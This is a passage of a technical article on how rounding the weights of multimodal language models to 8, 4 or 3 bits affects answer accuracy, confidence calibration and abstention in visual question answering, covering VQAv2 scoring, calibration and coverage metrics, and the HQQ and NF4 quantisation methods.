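# How post-training quantisation affects overconfidence and reliability in visual question answering by multimodal language models

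## Background: visual question answering, answer confidence and weight precision

Post-training quantisation shrinks a trained neural network by rounding its weights, which are usually stored as 16-bit numbers, to 8, 4 or 3 bits without further training. Engineers use it on multimodal language models, which take an image and text as input and generate text, because these models have billions of weights and phones and other small devices have little memory. One standard task for these models is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model gives a short answer to a question about a picture, such as "How many bikes are there?" Rounding the weights changes some of the answers, and it also changes the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to an answer. Users often have little other information to help them decide which answers to trust. A model is overconfident when its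 average confidence is higher than its accuracy.

### From an image to an answer

Most of these models have three parts, which *Qwen2-VL* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) lists as a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The connector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. In Qwen2-VL, a 224 by 224 pixel image yields 256 patches. The connector merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, which leaves 64, and start and end markers bring the total to 66. The newer Qwen3-VL keeps the same three parts (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

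The visual tokens and the tokens of the question then form a single sequence, and the language model processes all of it together. Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024), in *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, describe this design, which they used for their own model Idefics3-8B, as the one that most recent models have adopted. (The main alternative, found in Llama 3-V, passes the image features in through extra layers inside the language model.)

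The language model generates an answer one token at a time, computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Under greedy decoding, the software appends the most probable token to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. Each token in the answer therefore has a probability that the model assigned to it.

### How VQAv2 scores an answer

Most of the numbers on this subject come from the VQAv2 benchmark. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) built it, in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, because the first version of the dataset rewarded guessing from the question alone. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87% without looking at the image. To fix this, they showed crowd workers a question, its answer and 24 images similar to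 the original, and asked them to pick an image for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. The workers found none for 22% of the questions. The finished dataset has about 1.1 million image-question pairs, and a large part of them match the same question with two similar images that have different answers. These matched images are useful for testing confidence, because a model that derives "tennis" from the wording alone will be just as sure of it when the picture shows a baseball game.

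Ten people answer each question, and they often disagree. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, therefore gave partial credit. If $n$ of the ten people gave exactly the model's answer, the score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right).$$

The official evaluation code calculates the score slightly differently. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, the code computes the score against every possible set of nine annotators and takes the average, to keep machine scores consistent with human ones (a human's answer has only nine others to match). *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives this average in closed form as $\min(0.3n, 1)$. One match scores 0.3, two score 0.6, three score 0.9, and four or more score 1.

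The scoring code puts both answers in lower case, removes articles and most punctuation, and turns number words into digits, so "Two" matches "2". The resulting strings must be identical to match. This is workable because 89% of the human answers that Agrawal and colleagues collected are a single word, but a model that replies with a correct full sentence will normally score zero. Because answers can earn partial credit, a confidence of 0.8 is accurate if the answers given with that confidence earn 0.8 points on average.

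### What counts as confidence

The simplest source of confidence is that trail of token probabilities. Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, use a measure known as MaxProb, the product of the probabilities of all generated tokens:

$$g(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(t_k \mid x, t_{<k}),$$

where $x$ is the image with its question, $t_k$ is the $k$-th token of the answer and $t_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose that the answer is "traffic light", that the model gives "traffic" a probability of 0.95, and that it gives "light" 0.60 once "traffic" is in place. MaxProb is then 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57.

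Other studies measure confidence in the same answer differently. The mean token probability is the average, here 0.775. The geometric mean is the $n$-th root of the product, here 0.755, and unlike the product it does not shrink merely because an answer is long. A confidence stated in words is a figure, such as "80%", that the model writes when asked, and it need not match the token probabilities.

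The choice of confidence definition can affect how large an effect looks. If an answer has ten tokens, each with probability 0.95, and rounding lowers each probability to 0.93, the geometric mean falls by 0.02, while MaxProb, the product of the token probabilities, falls from 0.60 to 0.48. The definitions usually give similar values for the one-word answers of VQAv2, but for longer answers, results under one definition are a poor guide to results under another.

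MaxProb measures the probability of a string, so it can be too low when an answer has more than one correct wording. If five annotators wrote "couch" and five wrote "sofa", either word earns full marks, but a model that divides its probability evenly between the two reports a confidence of only 0.5. Overconfidence is the more usual error, however. Kurz and colleagues describe MaxProb as often overconfident and poorly calibrated, where calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy.

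### Rounding the weights

Nearly all the memory that a model takes up goes to its weights, the numbers that training has fixed and that multiply the signals passing through each layer. Uniform quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. In the version that Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MBQ*, give for weights, the grid for $b$ bits runs from the smallest weight to the largest:

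$$S = \frac{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}{2^b - 1}, \qquad q = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w - w_{\min}}{S}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = w_{\min} + S q.$$

The scale $S$ is the distance between neighbouring grid points. The zero-point is the value that the integer 0 represents, here the smallest weight. The file stores only the integers $q$, the scale $S$ and the zero-point, and the software computes the approximate weight $\hat{w}$ from them when needed. Some implementations define the zero-point differently. In *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018), it is an integer, which guarantees that a weight of exactly zero stays zero.

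Take the four weights −0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.90, whose range is 1.20. The two at the ends sit on grid points and survive intact. The two in the middle move:

| Bits | Grid points | Step | Largest possible error | 0.05 becomes | 0.12 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.048 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The largest possible error is half a step. At 3 bits the two middle weights land on the same point, and whatever the network did with the difference between them is gone. (That 0.05 comes out closer at 3 bits than at 4 is luck.)

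The weight of 0.90 causes most of the rounding error in this example. Without it, the range would be 0.42 and the 4-bit step 0.028, about a third of what it was. One unusually large weight coarsens the grid for all the weights that share its scale, so engineers rarely use a single scale for a whole layer. They divide the weights into groups, each with its own scale and zero-point; Li and colleagues put 128 weights in a group. Smaller groups give finer grids but require keeping track of more scales, as Gholami, Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Quantization Methods for Efficient Neural Network Inference*.

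### Weights, activations and the meaning of "4-bit"

Quantisation can round a layer's activations, the inputs it receives from the previous layer, as well as the weights that multiply them. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, which is called weight-only quantisation, and W4A8 means 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. With W4A16 the processor fetches less data from memory but still multiplies in 16 bits, whereas W4A8 lets it use faster low-precision arithmetic. Activations are harder to round well than weights because their range varies from input to input, so the software has to either compute the range during inference or fix it in advance.

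The label "4-bit" is therefore incomplete, because models with 4-bit weights can differ in activation precision. *Rethinking Post-Training Quantization for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-32B, quantised with the method of Li and colleagues, keeps 96.3% of its 16-bit score at W4A8 and 92.7% at W4A6. The weight grids can also differ. Weight-and-activation methods commonly use a symmetric grid, centred on zero and wide enough for the largest absolute value. For the four weights above, this gives a 4-bit step of 0.90/7, or about 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the grid fitted to their actual range. *Beyond Reconstruction Loss in Post-Training Quantization* (2026) tests its methods at both W3A16 and W4A8, and results from the two settings should not be ranked together. Kurz and colleagues round only the weights, so their int8, int4 and int3 correspond to W8A16, W4A16 and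 W3A16.

Post-training quantisation rounds a network's weights without training it further. In quantisation-aware training, the alternative, engineers continue training the network with its weights already on the grid, so that it can adapt to the rounding. Gholami and colleagues note that this may take several hundred passes over the training data. It generally preserves more accuracy, especially at low bit widths, but few people who download a model of several billion weights have the data or the computers for it. Data-free post-training methods, such as HQQ (half-quadratic quantisation), choose the grid from the weights alone. Data-aware methods, such as the modality-balanced quantisation (MBQ) of Li and colleagues, also run a small set of sample inputs through the model to find out which errors do harm. Papers call those inputs a "calibration set", but "sample set" is clearer because they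 have nothing to do with the calibration of confidence.

### How much memory it saves

Seven billion weights take up 14 gigabytes (GB) when each is stored at 16 bits, or two bytes. They need 7 GB at 8 bits, 3.5 GB at 4 bits and about 2.6 GB at 3 bits. Kurz and colleagues put the saving from 16 to 4 bits at roughly 75%, which matches these figures.

In practice, quantising a model from 16 bits to 4 saves less than three quarters of its memory. Storing a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit zero-point for every 128 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which brings the total to 4.25 bits. More important, some of the model usually stays at 16 bits. *Qwen2-VL* lists its "7B" model as a language model of 7.6 billion weights and a vision encoder of 675 million, which together take up about 16.6 GB at 16 bits. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) follows earlier multimodal work in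 quantising only the language model. Doing the same to Qwen2-VL-7B at 4.25 bits would reduce the language model to about 4.0 GB and leave the encoder at 1.4 GB, a total saving of about two thirds.

In *GHOST-Q*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) loaded three models of about 8 billion weights at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced grid points. They converted 92 to 93% of the weights in linear layers, across both the vision and the language parts, but left the final output layer at 16 bits. Qwen3-VL-8B shrank from 16.33 GiB to 9.33 GiB at 8 bits and 5.83 GiB at 4 bits. Across the three models, the savings were 43 to 44% at 8 bits and 64 to 66% at 4 bits, below the theoretical 50% and 75%. The typical response time on an A100 graphics processor rose by between 2% and 280%, depending on the model and format. This slowdown was due to the software Rehman and Shafique used.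 Li and colleagues wrote their own routine for 3-bit weights and cut the time per generated token from 29.6 to 21.1 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

### Same score, different errors

People who compress a model normally compare its accuracy before and after, and look no further if the score has barely changed. Rehman and Shafique's results show that many individual answers can change even when accuracy barely does. Idefics3-8B in NF4 scored 0.4 points higher than the 16-bit original on MMStar, a general test of image understanding. On POPE, a test of 9,000 questions about which objects are in a picture, 257 right answers became wrong and 145 wrong answers became right. Accuracy on POPE fell by only 1.2 points because most of these 402 changes cancelled out.

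Their comparison covers the models' answers but not their confidence, which determines what a user can do about the remaining errors. Imagine two compressed models that each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, so that an accuracy table would show them as equal. The first assigns a confidence of 0.9 to its right answers and 0.3 to its wrong ones, so a program that discards every answer below 0.5 will pass on no errors. The second assigns 0.9 to every answer, so its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 0.1 and no threshold can separate the 20 wrong answers from the rest.

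Kurz and colleagues tested whether a model that keeps its accuracy after compression also keeps a confidence signal that distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. They quantised Qwen2-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B with one data-free and one data-aware method at each of the three bit widths, and evaluated them on VQAv2 and on two datasets of less familiar images and questions.

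## How calibration, ranking and abstention are measured

Besides accuracy, Kurz and colleagues report expected calibration error, coverage at risk, the area under the risk-coverage curve, and effective reliability. Expected calibration error measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The other three are used for selective prediction, in which a system returns an answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. They depend mainly on ranking, meaning how consistently the model gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

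In the formulas below, $N$ is the number of questions in the test set, $g_i$ is the model's confidence in its answer to question $i$, and $s_i$ is the score of that answer. The score is 1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong, or a fraction such as 0.6 where VQA gives partial credit.

### Expected calibration error and the signed gap

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts the answers by confidence into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, usually of equal width, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

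$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m) - \operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\operatorname{acc}(B_m)$ is the mean score in the bin and $\operatorname{conf}(B_m)$ is the mean confidence. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, use the usual 15 bins. Kurz and colleagues do not state how many bins they use.

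Partial credit complicates the calculation of ECE. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) computed ECE by counting only the most frequent human answer as right. If five of the ten annotators gave one answer and four gave another, the second counts as wrong, although it earns full marks under the VQA score. ECE values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both scored answers the same way.

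Because of the absolute value, ECE does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. The signed gap does:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (g_i - s_i) = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024), in *Overconfidence is Key*, proposed this quantity as the "net calibration error", but with the opposite sign, so their negative values mean overconfidence. It needs no bins, because the binned differences add up to the overall difference. Its absolute value never exceeds the ECE, and the two are equal only if no two bins err in opposite directions. On mathematical word problems, GPT-3.5's stated confidence averaged 99.8% and its accuracy was 25%, so both measures came to 74.8 points. When the same model classified sentences as positive or negative, its ECE was 3.55 points but its signed gap was only 0.15, because overconfidence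 in some bins cancelled underconfidence in others. A signed gap near zero therefore does not prove good calibration, and Groot and Valdenegro-Toro recommend reporting both numbers. Kurz and colleagues report only ECE, so their results do not show the direction of any change.

### Risk, coverage and coverage at risk

For a confidence threshold $\gamma$, coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers:

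$$C(\gamma) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \gamma], \qquad R(\gamma) = \frac{\sum_i (1 - s_i)\,\mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \gamma]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g_i \ge \gamma]}.$$

A VQA answer that scores 0.6 adds 0.4 of an error. Coverage at risk is the largest coverage that keeps the risk within a limit $r$:

$$C@r = \max_{\gamma}\, C(\gamma) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\gamma) \le r.$$

*Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the largest consecutive set of questions, counted from the most confident answer down, that stays within the limit. The risk can fall as less confident answers are added. If the most confident answer is wrong, for example, the risk starts at 100% and reaches 1% only after 99 right answers are added.

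Researchers set this threshold using the test set's correct answers, which users of a deployed model don't have. Whitehead and colleagues chose this procedure to compare the coverage of different models at exactly the same risk. Wieczorek and colleagues accept it for that reason but call it a weakness. To test how much it matters, Whitehead and colleagues also fitted a threshold for 1% risk on separate validation questions and applied it to the test questions, using an older model called VisualBERT. The actual risk was 1.11% with MaxProb and 1.22% with a Selector, a small extra network trained to predict whether an answer is right. These differences are small in absolute terms, but 1.22% is about a fifth more errors than the 1% target allows. Both sets of questions came from VQAv2, however, and Dancette and colleagues warn that thresholds do not carry over to unfamiliar inputs.

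### Good calibration with poor ranking

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions. Model A gives 60 answers at confidence 0.95, all of them right, and 40 at 0.70, of which 20 are right. Model B gives all 100 answers at confidence 0.70 and gets 70 right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Mean confidence | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Overconfidence | 0.05 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 |
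| Coverage at 1% risk | 60% | 0% |

Model A's ECE is $0.6 \times |1.00 - 0.95| + 0.4 \times |0.50 - 0.70| = 0.11$. It answers 60 questions without an error when the threshold is 0.95. Model B can only answer every question, at 30% risk, or none. Model B has the lower ECE, but only Model A is useful to someone who can tolerate at most one error in a hundred.

Model A's calibration is also easy to repair. Relabelling 0.95 as 1.00 and 0.70 as 0.50 brings its ECE to 0 and leaves its coverage at 60%, because the order of the answers does not change. Relabelling cannot help B, which gives every answer the same confidence. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, argue more generally that order-preserving corrections like this do little for selective prediction.

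The two measures can disagree in the same way for trained models. Wieczorek and colleagues trained ViLT, a small vision-language model, with a standard optimiser and with a variational one, which learns a distribution over each weight. When run on its mean weights alone, the variationally trained model had a worse ECE than the standard one (0.071 against 0.061) but better coverage at 1% risk (13.3% against 10.6%). Their accuracies were within 0.4 points of each other.

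### The ceiling that accuracy sets

Coverage at risk falls when ranking gets worse, but it also falls when accuracy does, since a model with fewer right answers has fewer to give. Suppose that a model is right on a share $a$ of all $N$ questions and answers a share $C$ of them at risk $r$. Then $(1-r)CN$ of the answers it gives are right, and it has only $aN$ right answers in total. It follows that

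$$(1-r)\,C N \le a N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C \le \frac{a}{1-r},$$

with an upper limit of 1. A model reaches this ceiling if it ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot state the bound the other way round: at any coverage $c$ greater than $a$, the best possible accuracy is $a/c$. At 1% risk the ceiling is 80.8% for model A, which covers 60%, and 70.7% for model B, which covers nothing.

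The ceiling helps separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of worse ranking. If quantisation lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 78%, the ceiling falls by only two points, from 80.8% to 78.8%. If the model's coverage at 1% risk also falls from 40% to 30%, most of that ten-point loss must come from worse ranking.

However, the confidence score does not account for all of the gap between a model and its ceiling. Rabanser and Papernot separate ranking error from noise in the data, such as ambiguous questions whose expected answer nobody could predict. If each of model B's answers really had a 70% chance of being right, a constant 0.70 would be the best possible confidence. A comparison of one model before and after quantisation uses the same questions, so this noise should affect both results about equally.

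For VQA's fractional scores the ceiling is only approximate. Whitehead and colleagues calculated the best coverage that perfect abstention could achieve for CLIP-ViL, a model with 70.01% accuracy:

| Risk limit | $a/(1-r)$ | Best possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| 5% | 73.7% | 71.9% |
| 10% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The formula is exact at risk limits of 10% and 20% but five points too high at 1%. CLIP-ViL earned at least some credit on 77.67% of the questions, and answering only those questions gives a risk of 9.86%. To meet a stricter limit, the model has to drop some of its partly right answers, even though their credit still counts towards $a$.

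### Measures that cover the whole ranking

Coverage at risk describes one point on a curve. To summarise the whole curve, let $R_k$ be the risk when the model answers only its $k$ most confident questions. The area under the risk-coverage curve is then approximately

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

and lower is better. (Kurz and colleagues label it AUC.) This measure also mixes accuracy with ranking. Under perfect ranking the risk is zero up to coverage $a$ and $1 - a/c$ beyond it, which gives a minimum area of

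$$\int_a^1 \left(1 - \frac{a}{c}\right) dc = 1 - a + a \ln a.$$

Even when confidence ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, the area under the risk-coverage curve is 0.021 at 80% accuracy and 0.050 at 70%. A drop in accuracy can therefore more than double the area without any loss of ranking. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) corrects for this by subtracting the minimum possible area to get the excess area. For CLIP-ViL with MaxProb, the area was 10.81% and the minimum was 5.27%, so about half of the area reflected accuracy alone.

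The area under the risk-coverage curve averages risk over all levels of coverage, so it can change little even when coverage at low risk changes a lot. Replacing MaxProb with the Selector reduced CLIP-ViL's area only from 10.81% to 10.18%, but raised its coverage at 1% risk from 6.8% to 15.7%.

Error-detection AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking with less influence from accuracy. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ right answers and $n_-$ wrong ones, and ties counted as half,

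$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \left( \mathbb{1}[g_i > g_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[g_i = g_j] \right).$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Model A scores 0.875 and model B 0.5. AUROC is undefined if a model makes no errors, and computing it requires converting partial credit to right or wrong.

AUROC is also a poor guide to coverage at low risk, because a wrongly ordered pair of answers lowers it by the same amount wherever the pair falls in the ranking. Consider a model that answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. If ten of the wrong answers have the highest confidence and the other 190 the lowest, AUROC is 0.95, but coverage at 1% risk is zero, because the risk is still 10/810, or 1.2%, after all 800 right answers. If instead 760 right answers come first, followed by the 200 wrong ones and then the other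 40 right ones, AUROC is again 0.95, but coverage at 1% risk is 76.7%.

### Effective reliability

Sometimes it is easier to say what an error costs than to set a limit on the error rate. For such cases Whitehead and colleagues proposed effective reliability, $\Phi_c$, the average over all questions of

$$\phi_c(i) = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if the model answers and } s_i > 0,\\ -c & \text{if the model answers and } s_i = 0,\\ 0 & \text{if the model abstains.} \end{cases}$$

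If an answer is either right or wrong and has probability $p$ of being right, giving it is worthwhile when $p - (1-p)c > 0$, that is, when $p > c/(1+c)$. The model should be at least 91% sure for $c = 10$ and 99% sure for $c = 100$, the two penalties for a wrong answer that Kurz and colleagues use. With perfect abstention, $\Phi_c$ equals accuracy. CLIP-ViL, whose accuracy was 70%, had a $\Phi_c$ of 21.9% at $c = 10$ and 2.8% at $c = 100$ when it used MaxProb to decide when to abstain. Without abstention, the values were −153% and −2,163%.

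The threshold for $\Phi_c$ comes from held-out data. Whitehead and colleagues chose the value that maximised $\Phi_c$ on validation questions and applied it unchanged to the test set, and Kurz and colleagues chose theirs on a held-out part of VQAv2. A threshold that transfers badly therefore lowers $\Phi_c$ but cannot affect coverage at risk. If $\Phi_c$ is negative, a model that never answered would have scored higher. The two measures also treat partly right answers differently. An answer that scores 0.3 adds 0.3 to the total for $\Phi_c$, with no penalty, but adds 0.7 of an error to the risk.

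### Where ECE misleads

A model's ECE depends on the number and placement of the bins, as *V-ECE* (2026) points out. With 10 or 15 equal bins, model A's two groups of answers fall into separate bins and its ECE is 0.11. With two bins split at 0.5, all its answers fall into the same bin, so the underconfidence at 0.95 offsets some of the overconfidence at 0.70 and the ECE drops to 0.05. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind in real experiments with 15 bins.

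With too many bins, each holds too few answers for a good estimate of accuracy, as *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) explains. If a bin holds ten answers at confidence 0.85, the model can get eight or nine right but not eight and a half, so the bin shows a gap of at least 0.05 even if the model is perfectly calibrated. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test examples, and the bound on the error shrinks at the same rate, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many questions.

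Equal-width bins also group together high-confidence answers that selective prediction needs to distinguish. With 15 bins, the top bin covers confidences from 0.933 to 1, so ECE cannot show whether answers at 0.999 are more accurate than answers at 0.94. Coverage at 1% risk may depend on that difference.

The most serious weakness of ECE, as model B shows, is that a constant confidence equal to the accuracy has an ECE of zero but contains no information about individual answers. Ferdous found a similar case in Qwen2-VL-2B at 16 bits, where choosing between two confidence signals by ECE would have meant choosing the much less informative one. The confidence that the model stated in words had an ECE of 0.011 but an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Its mean token probability had a higher ECE, 0.053, but an AUROC of 0.95 on the same answers.

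### How few errors decide coverage at 0.5% risk

At 0.5% risk, a model needs 199 right answers for each wrong one. On a test set of 1,000 questions, a model with coverage below 20% therefore cannot give a single completely wrong answer. Whitehead and colleagues tested on 106,338 questions. A model with 5% coverage would answer about 5,300 of these, and at 0.5% risk no more than 26 of its answers could be completely wrong. A few dozen confident errors, or a few mistakes by the annotators, can therefore change the result noticeably. Whitehead and colleagues checked by hand the errors that lowered $\Phi_{100}$ and judged that about 7% of the answers marked wrong were acceptable, but removing the penalty for these did not change which confidence method performed best.

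Wieczorek and colleagues found their results stable only down to a risk of about 0.5% and up to a cost of about $c = 100$, which are the strictest settings that Kurz and colleagues report. Coverage can be erratic even at 1% risk. Dancette and colleagues trained OFA-Base with and without extra data. The extra data raised accuracy from 74.9% to 75.2% and coverage at 5% risk from 45.6% to 46.2%, but coverage at 1% risk rose from 3.5% to 14.9%. For the larger OFA-Large, the same data also raised accuracy slightly, but coverage at 1% risk fell from 20.6% to 16.3%. These swings suggest that a coverage difference of a point or two at 0.5% risk, measured once on one model, is weak evidence that one quantisation method ranks answers better than another. They are not an estimate of the noise in a quantisation experiment, because retraining changes a model in more ways than rounding its weights does.

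## Data-free quantisation: choosing the rounding from the weights alone

Kurz and colleagues tested one data-free method, half-quadratic quantisation (HQQ). Rehman and Shafique used two others, the 4-bit format NF4 and the 8-bit scheme LLM.int8(). All three refine plain rounding.

### Round-to-nearest and the large weight

Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, uses the evenly spaced grid described in the background section, so one unusually large weight coarsens the step for its whole group. Suppose that 127 of the 128 weights in a group lie evenly between −0.06 and 0.06, and that the last one is 0.30. This single weight widens the range from 0.12 to 0.36 and so triples the step:

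| Bits | Step without the large weight | Step with it | Grid points left for the other 127 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0005 | 0.0014 | 86 of 256 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 6 of 16 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.051 | 3 of 8 |

At 4 bits, nine of the sixteen grid points fall in the empty stretch between the ordinary weights and the large one. The mean squared error grows with the square of the step, so tripling the step raises it about ninefold. At 8 bits the wider step does little harm, because 86 grid points still cover the ordinary weights. *LQ-LoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning compressed models, notes that round-to-nearest has proved difficult to use at 4 bits and below.

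With smaller groups, a large weight affects fewer other weights. Another remedy is to narrow the grid so that it excludes the large weight. If the grid covers only −0.06 to 0.06, the software has to store 0.30 as 0.06, an error of 0.24, but it can store the other 127 weights with a fine step again. Whether this is an improvement depends on how one adds up the errors.

### Half-quadratic quantisation

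Badri and Shaji (2023), in *Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models*, add them up in a way that tolerates a few large errors. They write the rounding as

$$W_q = \operatorname{round}(W/s + z), \qquad \hat{W} = s\,(W_q - z),$$

where $s$ is the scale and $z$ is the zero-point, here counted in steps. The aim, as set out in Dropbox's republication of their post, is to choose $z$ and $s$ so that $\varphi(W - \hat{W})$ is as small as possible. The function $\varphi$ adds up the absolute errors after raising each to a power $p$ below 1, and Badri and Shaji use $p = 0.7$. In the example above, this reverses the preference between the two 4-bit grids:

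| | Grid from −0.06 to 0.30 | Grid from −0.06 to 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 0.006 | 0.058 |
| Sum of errors to the power 0.7 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

The total squared error is lower with the wide grid, which avoids a large error on the large weight. If the absolute errors are raised to the power 0.7 instead, the total is lower with the narrow grid, because one large error adds less to the total than many small ones.

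A power below 1 makes the problem non-convex, and Badri and Shaji report that ordinary gradient-based optimisation fails on it. They therefore introduce an auxiliary variable $W_e$, an adjustable copy of the errors, and minimise

$$\varphi(W_e) + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\bigl\|W_e - (W - \hat{W})\bigr\|_2^2.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how closely the copy must match the real errors. The solver then repeats these steps:

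1. It holds the grid still and shrinks each error $x$ to $\operatorname{sign}(x)\,\max\bigl(0,\ |x| - |x|^{p-1}/\beta\bigr)$, which becomes the new entry in $W_e$. Since $p - 1$ is negative, the formula subtracts more from small errors than from large ones. Small errors become zero and large ones survive almost intact.
2. It holds $W_e$ still and sets the zero-point to the group's average of $W_q - (W - W_e)/s$. The large errors recorded in $W_e$ drop out of this average, so they do not pull the grid towards them.
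3. It multiplies $\beta$ by 1.01 and starts again, for at most 20 rounds. It stops earlier if the error no longer improves.

Both updates are calculated directly from formulas, so the solver computes no gradients. Badri and Shaji found it more than 100 times faster than gradient-based optimisation on Llama-2-7B, a text-only language model.

Kurz and colleagues write that HQQ optimises both the scale and the zero-point. Badri and Shaji state the problem for both, but then fix the scale to simplify it and optimise only the zero-point. This difference matters for outliers. In the example, the 0.7 power favours a narrower grid, but with the scale fixed, the step stays at 0.024 and HQQ can only shift the grid. Most of the protection against a large weight therefore has to come from small groups.

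With the published settings, the tolerance for large errors also has little effect. $\beta$ starts at 1, and at that value the shrinkage formula turns every error below 1 into zero. After 20 rounds the cut-off is still about 0.86. Most language-model weights and their rounding errors are far smaller than that. Unless the software rescales the weights first, $W_e$ stays at zero and the solver picks the zero-point at which the group's errors average zero, which is the ordinary least-squares answer. For the four weights from the background section (−0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.90) at 4 bits, one update moves the zero-point from 3.75 to 3.59 and cuts the sum of squared errors from 0.0013 to 0.0007, but the sum of errors to the power 0.7 rises from 0.15 to 0.18. Badri and Shaji say they have not experimented much with the settings.

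HQQ nevertheless does well in their tests. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text, on Llama-2-7B. The 16-bit model scored 5.18. GPTQ and AWQ are data-aware methods, and bitsandbytes is the software library that provides NF4 and LLM.int8():

| Method | Sample set | Weights per group | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes | no | 64 (at 4 bits) | 5.22 | 5.43 | – |
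| HQQ | no | 128 | 5.19 | 5.35 | 6.20 |
| HQQ | no | 64 | – | 5.30 | 5.82 |
| GPTQ | yes | 128 | 5.19 | 5.41 | 6.30 |
| GPTQ | yes | 64 | – | 5.38 | 6.10 |
| AWQ | yes | 128 | – | 5.32 | – |
| AWQ | yes | 64 | – | 5.28 | – |

HQQ matches or beats GPTQ throughout and comes close to AWQ at 4 bits. These are the inventors' own results, and they include no row for round-to-nearest with the same groups, so it is unclear how much the solver improves on grouping alone. At 3 bits, halving the group size lowers HQQ's perplexity from 6.20 to 5.82, but the extra scales and zero-points take up memory. The 3-bit model with groups of 64 needed 4.5 GB, while the much better 4-bit model with groups of 128 needed 4.6 GB. Kurz and colleagues do not give the group size they used for HQQ, which makes their 3-bit results harder to compare with others.

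Badri and Shaji also quantised three CLIP image encoders, which are of the same general kind as the vision encoders in multimodal models. They measured each encoder's accuracy at classifying photographs without training on the categories. At 3 bits, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 75.5% for the largest encoder and from 66.4% to 48.1% for the smallest.

### NF4: more levels where the weights are

Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so an evenly spaced grid has too few levels near zero and too many at the ends. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) designed the 4-bit NormalFloat format (NF4) in *QLoRA* to correct this. They started from the quantiles of a normal distribution, the values that cut it into slices of equal probability, and placed a level midway between each pair of neighbouring quantiles. They then scaled the levels to run from −1 to 1. Weights that follow a normal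 distribution should use all sixteen levels about equally often.

To represent zero exactly, they built the negative and positive halves separately and merged the zero that both contained. The resulting levels, to three decimals, are −1, −0.696, −0.525, −0.395, −0.284, −0.185, −0.091, 0, 0.080, 0.161, 0.246, 0.338, 0.441, 0.563, 0.723 and 1. For a block of weights $u_1, \dots, u_B$, the software divides each weight by the largest absolute value in the block, $s$, and stores the index of the nearest level:

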